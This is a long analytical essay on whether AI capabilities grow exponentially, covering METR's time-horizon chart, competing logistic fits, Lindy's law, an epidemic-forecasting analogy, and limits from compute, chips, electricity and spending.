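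The rule of thumb is approximate, and because it is used in an exponent, small errors in it change the result much more. The yearly factor would be 11 at four points per doubling and 5 at six.

### Does capability have a natural scale?

To say whether capability itself grows linearly or exponentially, we would need a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of capability. Physicists took a long time to develop such a scale for temperature, and no comparable theory exists for AI. Benchmark scores, the ECI and the time horizon put models in much the same order, but that order doesn't show how far apart the models are. In the ECI, the size of the step from a benchmark score of 88% to 95% depends on Epoch's logistic formula. A different S-shaped formula might fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently.

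Hours look more solid because they have a true zero and two hours is twice one hour, but the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. An exam question that takes a doctoral student in mathematics half an hour might take other people weeks with the textbooks, yet few would say that the student has hundreds of times their mathematical ability. If people generally need several times as long for each step up in difficulty, an AI that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon, and the exponential would reflect how long hard tasks take people. Treating hours as amounts of capability would also oddly imply that the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a bigger advance than the entire previous history of AI, since the horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12.

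The evidence that economic value rises in proportion to the time horizon is weak, though the claim is reasonable, since employers pay for hours and a system that handles tasks twice as long may be worth twice as much, whatever has happened to its "ability". In METR's studies of programmers, the measured effect of AI tools ranged from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up while horizons rose from about one hour to about five. When OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict how often they succeeded. Measured in the same way, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, so the length of the horizon also depends on the type of work.

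Forecasting is still possible without a natural scale. If a model becomes able to carry out a particular attack in March 2028, that date is the same on every axis. The axis matters when a forecaster assumes that a straight line on it will continue. It is safer to forecast quantities that matter in themselves, such as what a job costs, how long it takes and which tasks get done.

METR's *expenditure horizon* measures AI capability in money. It is the budget at which an AI system and a human expert achieve the same improvement, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains. The AI achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human on larger ones. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% speed-up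 required about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. The models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and one contest is weak evidence about other research. But a dollar is worth the same at both ends of the scale, and readers can understand how much a tenfold rise would be.

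### Is 50% success too low a bar?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, responded in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to online alarm about Mythos Preview's result on METR's chart. He argued that generative AI's main problem is unreliability, which a test with a 50% success threshold does not address. METR's suite seemed to run out of sufficiently hard tasks only at that threshold, and it could still measure plenty of further progress at 80% or 95%. He also noted that the chart covers only software tasks, and that Mythos was close to the trend on the broader ECI.

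A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Naam puts Mythos Preview's horizon at 4 hours for 80% success and at least 16 hours for 50%. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, but its fitted curve implies a 95% horizon of about two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. Those last two figures are unreliable, because a logistic curve fits least reliably at its ends, where a few broken tasks can distort it. They do show, however, that the model could not dependably complete five-hour tasks.

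The success threshold has less effect on the growth rate. If the steepness β stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same pace. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark, but accepts that models improve at similar rates at both thresholds. Individual models can depart from this pattern. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but was about level with older models at 80%.

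The appropriate success rate depends on the consequences of failure. A company that lets an AI system act for customers unsupervised may need 99% or more, while a programmer who can quickly test each result may accept 50%. Some attackers can also check results and discard the failures. If failed attempts had no consequences and each attempt were independent, five tries at 50% would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower, but the 50% horizon may still be more informative for such an attacker. Marcus's objection is strongest where errors have serious consequences or are hard to notice.

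### What happens on real work

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI in everyday research. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company said it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that overall progress would probably be slower than the growth in its measures of activity.

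The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers assignments that OpenAI researchers gave to AI agents. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success means completion without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agents succeeded in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

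METR's formula turns these percentages into rough horizons, with the two groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, so the curve became flatter. The 80% horizon barely changed, while the 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. Two groups of tasks provide little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside the range they cover.

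Naam used the fuller data and got similar results. He estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, after adjusting it upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and faults in the agents' tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes, based on a chart covering only one period that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, and concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about AI's current level and future growth.

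There are two reasons not to compare these figures directly. METR's task times are for someone new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert might do the same task up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, that alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. The longer horizons in his comparison are also partly converted from ECI scores, so they carry the uncertainty of the five-point rule.

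The tasks also differ, because METR gives every model a common suite, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose each day what to delegate. The success rate will understate progress if they delegate harder work as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those. For example, a higher share of monitoring jobs would raise the average even if no agent had improved. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show growth, and their mix of tasks may differ from OpenAI's.

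None of this makes METR's tasks fully representative of real work. Witkin lists ways they are easier than real tasks, several of which METR itself acknowledges: a program can score them, they involve no other people or agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few of them. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also says its models do worse on employees' assignments than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

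Differences in growth rate matter more for a forecast than differences in level. At one doubling every 4.3 months, a constant 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of less than two years, and a threefold gap to about seven months. If the 80% horizon on real work doubles only every year and a half, reliable automation of long tasks is much further away than METR's chart suggests, and the delay grows every month. OpenAI's figures suggest slower growth at 80%, but they cover only a few months at one company, and the mix of tasks may have changed in that time.

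## Can the data tell an exponential from a curve that will soon flatten?

A logistic curve and an exponential can start at the same value and grow at almost the same pace for years. The table compares an exponential that starts at 1 and doubles every year with a logistic curve that has the same start and a ceiling of 100. Their formulas are 2^t and 100/(1 + 99·2^(−t)).

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Gap |
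|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 3% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 13% |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 24% |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 56% |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 72% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 91% |

The percentage gap between the logistic curve and the exponential nearly equals the share of its ceiling that the logistic curve has reached. In year 4, the logistic curve is at 14% of its ceiling and 13% below the exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes logistic growth as exponential growth minus a term that stays small until the ceiling is near. So if a measurement can be wrong by 40%, we can't use it to detect the ceiling until capability reaches about 40% of that ceiling.

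Errors of that size are common in AI measurements. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, some of its estimates changed by more than half. The lower end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 58% below the estimate. In the table, the two curves don't differ by 58% until after year 7, when the logistic curve has passed its inflection point.

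The table also makes the problem look easier than it is, because a forecaster has to estimate the doubling time from the same data. Suppose a forecaster fits an exponential to only the logistic readings for years 0 to 5. The best fit doubles every 13 months, passes within 6% of all six readings, and has an R² (the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for) of 0.999. But it predicts about 640 for year 10, seven times the true value of 91.

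### METR's reasons for choosing an exponential

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time-horizon chart, uses an exponential mainly because it is simple and fits well. The exponential has only two parameters and an R² of at least 0.96 across 12 frontier models, while a straight line in hours and a hyperbola both fit poorly. Because there were so few models, the team expected any curve with more parameters to overfit the noise in the data and forecast badly.

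They also measured models from 2023 to 2025 on only the longer tasks and found a doubling time of 172 days. The full series since 2019 gave 207 days, a difference within the margin of error. They also looked for a plateau on "messier" tasks, which have features of real work such as unclear feedback. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 on both messy and tidy tasks.

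None of this rules out a logistic curve, and Kwa and colleagues don't claim it does. They write that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential, and that without signs of levelling off it is essentially impossible to predict whether or when a plateau will come. This is a sound reason to use the exponential as a working description. The R² adds little support for the exponential, since an exponential fitted to the invented logistic curve had an even higher R².

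### A logistic curve with its inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support an exponential. They took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and fitted the curve

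h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, d is the release date, σ is the standard logistic function and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point of the best fit fell on 6 June 2025, so the horizon's monthly gains would already have been shrinking when they wrote. The best models of spring 2025 had horizons of a little under two hours, and the ceiling is twice the value at the inflection point, so this curve levels off somewhere between three and four hours.

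The mean squared error of the logistic curve was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't fair. Much of the logistic curve's advantage comes from how the two teams measure errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fit the horizon itself, so the newest models almost entirely determine the result. Predicting 20 seconds for GPT-2, whose horizon is 2 seconds, is a tenfold miss but an error of 0.3 minutes. Predicting 198 minutes for a model with a horizon of 180 minutes is a 10% miss, yet its squared error is 3,600 times as large. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter, and the researchers scored both curves on the data used to fit them.

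Their other model splits capability into two parts. *Base* capability comes from larger models and more data, while *reasoning* capability comes from the extra training that reasoning models receive. The two multiply each other:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training, and base capability and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability, shortly after the first reasoning model appeared, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

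Ge and colleagues analyze a simplified version that multiplies several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. They prove that the product grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last inflection point, and then levels off. The airspeed record followed a similar pattern as new engine types were introduced. On this account, progress in AI stays exponential only if people keep finding new components as important as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues leave open whether that will happen.

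The researchers acknowledge that their model assumes progress stops without new breakthroughs, so this plateau does not come from the data alone. When they let both parts grow exponentially instead, the error was 14 times as large, which they count as evidence for logistic growth. But the two-part logistic model had an error of 204, far worse than the single logistic curve's 27. The researchers estimated these two models by different methods, so neither figure helps much in deciding which model is right.

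They present all this as a competing hypothesis. They call continued exponential growth plausible, offer no rigorous forecast of their own, and say they want to show how fragile existing forecasts are. A later version, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract states the same goal and also calls for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. They make a strong case that the forecasts are fragile, but the new title claims more than that case supports, because the data can't settle whether growth is exponential.

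### How later models compared

The single logistic curve failed almost immediately. METR had already placed Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, above the curve's ceiling. Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded that ceiling even at the lower ends of their wide intervals, which were 5 hours and 8.5 hours respectively.

The two-part model took longer to test because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If GPT-5's three-hour horizon had doubled every seven months, as in METR's original trend, it would have reached about nine hours by then. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both include nine hours, so results from METR's old suite could not show whether the two-part model was right. The November results, in which the best models handle tasks about a working week long, are much harder to reconcile with a plateau that began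 in the summer.

These results count against two particular curves with low ceilings, not against logistic growth in general. If the ceiling were a working year of 2,000 hours, a horizon of 40 hours would be 2% of that ceiling, and the curve would lie only about 2% below an exponential, a gap too small to detect.

Recent evidence points, if anything, towards acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up.

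The shape an observer sees can depend on a few data points. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone can also be read as showing a single jump in capability, with Mythos, and otherwise growth at the old rate. He thinks that reading fails once METR adds the company's unreleased models.

At least one forecast of a slowdown is still unresolved. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of compute spending. This forecast is more informative than an inflection date taken from a fitted curve because it gives a cause. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, shows no slowdown so far.

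### Four trajectories that fit the same data

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's tasks with a Bayesian version of a model from educational testing. Like Epoch's index, the model estimates abilities and difficulties together, but it estimates difficulty for single tasks instead of whole benchmarks, so two tasks that take people the same time can differ in difficulty. The analyst fitted four different shapes for how ability changes over time. All four were about equally well calibrated, and their scores for predicting left-out data were too close to show which was best.

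The shapes describe ability, which corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the time horizon. Each therefore implies a different shape for the horizon itself:

| Ability over time | Time horizon | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | slower or faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
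| Saturating | levels off | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages for a 50% success rate. The analyst links the 125-year threshold to a forecast of fully automated coding. The dates under linear and quadratic growth differ by ten months at the nearer threshold and by two and a half years at the further one. The 95% interval for a one-month horizon runs from March 2028 to May 2029 under linear growth, and from March 2027 to October 2028 under quadratic growth. These intervals overlap, and they are probably too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact.

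The power law allowed growth either slower or faster than exponential, and the fit favoured faster. The analyst also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. The data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they gave almost no information about whether or when such a date would come.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the main analysis leaves out the oldest models. He guessed that linear growth in ability and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the whole period since 2019. When the analyst added the older data, the four shapes still scored about equally. But the longer series has a visible kink, and no single smooth curve fits it well. The choice of starting date therefore matters, and the analyst thinks the early points are of little use for forecasting.

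The success rate chosen can affect a forecast as much as the shape of the curve. Under linear growth, an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen one-month task arrives in October 2030, two years later than a 50% chance. METR's staff doubt the very low 80% horizons behind that date. For one recent model, the reanalysis estimated an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, while METR estimated 42. A statistician who works with METR suggested that the analyst had treated errors in guessed task times as real differences in difficulty. He thought only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had done them. If so, the measurements are weakest on long tasks, where an exponential and a plateau would first diverge.

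### Inflection points in hours and in ability

The reanalysis models ability as levelling off, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which also levels off, to the horizon in hours. An inflection point in ability has very different implications from one in the horizon.

Suppose ability is the number of times the horizon has doubled from one minute, and it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 16 doublings. At the inflection point, the horizon has doubled 8 times, to 256 minutes, or a little over four hours. The ceiling is 65,536 minutes, about 1,100 hours. If the horizon itself followed a logistic curve with its inflection point at 256 minutes, the ceiling would be only eight and a half hours. So "AI has passed its inflection point" could mean that the horizon will at most double, or that it will still grow 256-fold.

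A time horizon can also rise very steeply while ability stays finite. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI that could do every task human experts can do, however long, at the required success rate would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon will have grown faster than exponentially at some point.

The horizon scale is uneven even within its present range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian) re-estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks from the AI results. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who saw models progress quickly from 2 to 30 minutes could mistake this for a lasting acceleration, and the return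 to the normal pace for a plateau.

They do not dispute the exponential. When they plotted estimated ability against release date and rescaled the ability estimates, the points nearly matched those on METR's chart. The nearly straight line therefore doesn't depend on METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They checked their method on held-out tasks but not on later models, so their analysis does not test whether the trend will continue.

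### "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids"

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects to people who answer AI forecasts with this slogan (a *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve). He agrees that no process grows for ever, but says that people who make this point tend to expect the curve to bend at about the time they are speaking. He gives three examples.

The United Nations repeatedly predicted that the decline in countries' birth rates was about to slow, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. South Korea's may finally have levelled off, but those of Colombia and Chile were still falling when he wrote. Successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook* forecast that yearly solar installations would level out or even shrink, but they kept growing. His top example is the logistic curve by Ge and colleagues, which the next model released far exceeded.

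These cases show that experts can predict a turning point too early many times in a row. They don't show how often this happens, because Alexander chose them as failures. A fair count would also include correctly forecast turning points and trends that people extrapolated for too long, such as von Foerster's population curve.

Alexander thinks the best way to forecast the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends *Lindy's Law*, under which we should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. In his example, if all we know about a geyser is when it last erupted, another eruption within the hour seems likely after ten minutes of quiet and very unlikely after 100,000 years. Applied to AI scaling since 2019, the rule gives a default expectation of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends in less than two.

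### Testing the rule

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose that a trend lasts T years in total and that we come across it at a random moment, when it is t years old. Then t/T is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and

P(the trend lasts at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

With t = 7, the trend has a 50% chance of lasting another seven years. It has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting another two, so the chance that it ends within two years is 22%, as Alexander says. Seven years is the median remaining lifetime. Alexander also calls it the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a few extremely long-lived trends dominate it.

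The rule gives a very loose forecast. For a seven-year-old trend, the central 90% range for the time remaining runs from about four months to 133 years. The result also depends on when the trend began. The chance of a change within two years is 18% if we count from 2017, Alexander's other possible starting date, and 50% if we count from late 2024, when reasoning models arrived and growth seems to have sped up. The rule covers any change of shape, so a sudden acceleration would also end the trend.

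The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People usually argue about a trend only once it has become large, expensive or frightening. If they noticed trends only in the last third of each trend's duration, any trend they discussed would continue for at most half the time it had already lasted.

The rule has a mixed record on the cases elsewhere in this history of forecasts. Von Foerster's curve had fitted about 2,000 years of population data, but growth fell behind it 33 years later. The rule gives a break that early a probability of 1.6%. In Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs, trends seemed to last longer than the rule predicts, since forecasts from six years of data remained of some use up to 20 years ahead. If those trends had been six years old, the rule would have given each of them only a 23% chance of lasting 20 more years. But many were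 older than that, and the sample favoured technologies that improved.

The rule is still useful against overconfidence. A person with no model of AI progress has no good reason to be sure that the trend will or won't break within two years, and a 22% chance that it will is too high to ignore in a plan that depends on continued growth.

### Why a growing epidemic does not reveal its peak

Alexander uses epidemics as his example of a process that a forecaster can understand well enough to predict. It helps to know how fast an infection spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are still susceptible. But Castro, Ares and colleagues found in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (2020) that even a good model can't give a precise date for the peak while cases are still rising.

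They added lockdowns to a standard epidemic model. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. At the start, each infected person infects R₀ others on average. As the lockdown takes hold, this number falls towards

R₀ · p/(p + q)

If the result is below 1, cases peak and decline. If it is above 1, growth slows for a while and then becomes exponential again at a lower rate, until too few people are left to infect. For an invented disease with an R₀ of 3, a lockdown that leaves 30% of susceptible people free to move brings the result down to 0.9, and one that leaves 36% free brings it down to 1.08. The curve of cases bends under both lockdowns, but only the first brings the epidemic under control.

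Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's official figures up to 29 March 2020. It matched the past well, but its 95% forecast range ran from cases levelling off to cases still growing exponentially. It gave a 26% chance that cases would peak under the existing measures. Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, and cases peaked around 18 April. Even with three weeks of data from after the peak, the forecast date for cases to fall below 1,000 ranged over about three months.

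Better data would not have removed the problem. The researchers generated artificial case numbers from their own equations, with no gaps or errors, and fitted the model to the growing phase. Small differences in the estimated rates still led to very different projections, and adding more days of data did not always narrow their range. The preprint, *Predictability* (2020), adds that logistic curves can't represent growth that slows without stopping, because the formula always ends in a plateau. A logistic curve fitted to AI data will likewise have a ceiling and an inflection date, whether or not the real process does.

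The comparison with AI has limits. Spain was changing its policy every couple of weeks, and forecasts were least certain close to the threshold between control and spread. Nobody has identified a comparable threshold in AI. But epidemiologists understood how infections spread, while AI forecasters know much less about what drives capability growth. Epidemiologists also had evidence besides case counts. Antibody surveys in 2020 indicated that most people were still susceptible, so a slowdown could not mean that the virus was running out of people to infect. For AI, the equivalent evidence concerns the supply of chips, power, data and money, and a shortage of any of these might be visible before capability growth slows.

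## How far can chips, power, data and money carry AI growth?

Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, argues that AI growth will reach a limit quite soon, just as bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially only until they reach the edge. He names five constraints: compute, algorithms, training data, the pace of science and the unpredictability of the world. In his view, any one of these is enough to end exponential growth, so anyone who forecasts such growth is assuming that none of them will hold AI back.

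Hartmann's argument doesn't establish at what level a constraint would take effect, or whether it would stop growth or only slow it. He accepts that a limit would come too late if it applied only once AI had used up the resources of the universe. He puts the ceiling at about the level of "a very very intelligent human being" who remembers everything that humans know. In reply, Thomas Larsen also expects an S-curve but thinks it will top out far above human ability. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, far more slowly than computers work, and the birth canal limits the size of human brains but not of computers. Since both men expect a ceiling, proving that constraints exist can't settle how high it is.

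### Why steady gains need exponentially growing compute

*Scaling laws* are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how a model's error falls as developers train it with more compute. In the simplest form, error is a power of compute:

error = a·C^(−b)

Here C is compute, and a and b are constants. Multiplying compute by ten divides the error by the same factor, whatever the starting point. Fogelson and colleagues use an estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, so b is log 2 / log 90, or about 0.15.

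Suppose a developer wants to halve the error every T years. Compute must then grow 90-fold every T years:

C(t) = C₀·90^(t/T)

This is exponential growth. If the developer instead added compute equal to today's total every year, it would take 89 years to halve the error and about 8,000 more to halve it again. Fuller versions of the law also include a floor of error that no amount of compute removes.

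Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On the estimate that halving the error takes 90 times as much compute, that growth alone would halve the error every 2.8 years. The growth comes mainly from the cost of a training run, which rises about 3.5-fold a year, and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips, which rises about 1.49-fold a year, for a combined 5.2-fold increase. If spending stopped growing, better chips would still double compute every 1.7 years, compared with every five months now.

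### A forecast from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run, measured in arithmetic operations, that power, chips, data and communication delays would each allow by 2030. The last column below compares each limit with the training run for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5×10²⁶ operations, the most of any run Epoch AI knows of.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations | Multiple of Grok 4 |
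|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² | 120 to 400,000 |
| Communication delays | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 |

Combining the four, the study concluded that a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That run would be larger than GPT-4's by the same factor that GPT-4's was larger than GPT-2's. The forecast started from the largest runs of 2024 and extended the trend at the time, which was fourfold growth a year.

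So far, events fit the forecast. Fourfold growth from mid-2024 implied about 2×10²⁶ operations by mid-2025, and Grok 4, released that July, used more than twice as many. Reaching 2×10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would require a 400-fold increase over Grok 4, or about threefold a year. The leading companies no longer publish the sizes of their training runs, so later sizes are mostly unknown and the best evidence since then is about the inputs.

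### Spending

The 2024 study assessed what was technically feasible, not whether anyone would pay for it. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, it would cost $43 billion after three years, $525 billion after five ($1 billion × 3.5⁵) and $1.8 trillion after six. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. At 2.4-fold, the run would cost $80 billion after five years, with a range of $32 billion to $286 billion across that interval.

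Companies already invest on that scale, but across all their data centres rather than in single training runs. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that such spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with its earlier projection.

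Google, Meta and Amazon can no longer pay for AI growth entirely from their own earnings. They had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were short by $45.2 billion a year later, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five large technology companies sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Lenders and shareholders therefore have more say in how long the growth lasts. Alphabet's shares fell by over 12% the day after its results.

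Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analysts TrendForce that combined spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies will rise by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and by a further 60% in 2027. If all of it went on chips that gave 49% more computing power per dollar each year, spending in 2027 would buy 2.4 times as much new computing power as spending in 2026, well short of the fivefold growth in training compute.

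The leading AI developers can increase their compute faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start with 20%, quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, and hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. Quadrupling that total every year would require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 8% of today's world output.

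Epoch AI concludes that compute can't keep growing this fast unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect progress to stop when compute growth slows, because flat spending would still add chips for years and developers could train new models on the compute they already had. Limits on funding are therefore likely to slow growth around the end of the decade rather than stop it, though a sudden loss of investor confidence could slow it sooner.

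### Chips and memory

A modern AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, and a specialised factory packages them together. In 2024, Epoch AI identified packaging and memory, more than the processors themselves, as the main limits on supply. It expected the number of AI chips made to grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of new chips by 44% a year. Together, these rates mean that the computing power added each year would be 1.9 to 2.9 times the amount added the year before. The actual figure since 2024 has been about 2.5.

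At that pace, there would be enough chips for the forecast training run. It needs the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that one developer could get about a fifth of the supply, so the world would need about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, including about 13 million that year. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would pass 100 million in 2027. But the largest known data centre holds only 1.5 million, so a run of this size may have to use many sites at once.

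Computing capacity is still in short supply. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because capacity from other companies arrived late, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*. Memory is one cause of the shortage. Manufacturers increased output of fast memory partly by converting production lines that had made ordinary memory. Alderson notes in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type of ordinary memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects relief when new factories open in 2028, though this is one blogger's judgement.

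An AI company's customers and researchers compete for the same chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it relies on counts of the text that Google and other providers process, which give little information about the size of the models used. But users did notice a shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours and OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora. A company short of chips may train smaller models to keep its customers, although revenue from those customers also pays for more chips.

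### Electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 study expected power to be the first constraint to take effect. It started from Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had trained with 27 megawatts. The forecast run would be 5,000 times as large. By 2030, the study assumed, chips would do four times as much work per unit of energy, simpler arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

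27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5,600 MW

The study rounds this to 6 gigawatts (GW), which is about half a per cent of the United States' 1,200 GW of generating capacity, but several times as much as the largest aluminium smelters use.

Power plants are affordable at this scale. The study estimated that by 2030 power would cost about 40% as much as the chips it supplied. Delays are a larger problem than cost. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, but new power plants in the United States had recently waited about five years for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes about ten years. Developers can avoid some of the delay by generating power on site or by spreading a training run over several regions. The study's central estimate was that the best-supplied American company could gather about 8 GW for one run in 2030, within a range of 2 to 45 GW.

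Companies have since expanded quickly. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 GW in 2023 to 1.9 GW in 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. If OpenAI meets that forecast, its total capacity will pass 8 GW three years before the study's date, though customers will use much of it. A gigawatt-scale data centre now takes about two years to build, so any shortage in 2028 should already be visible in this year's construction plans.

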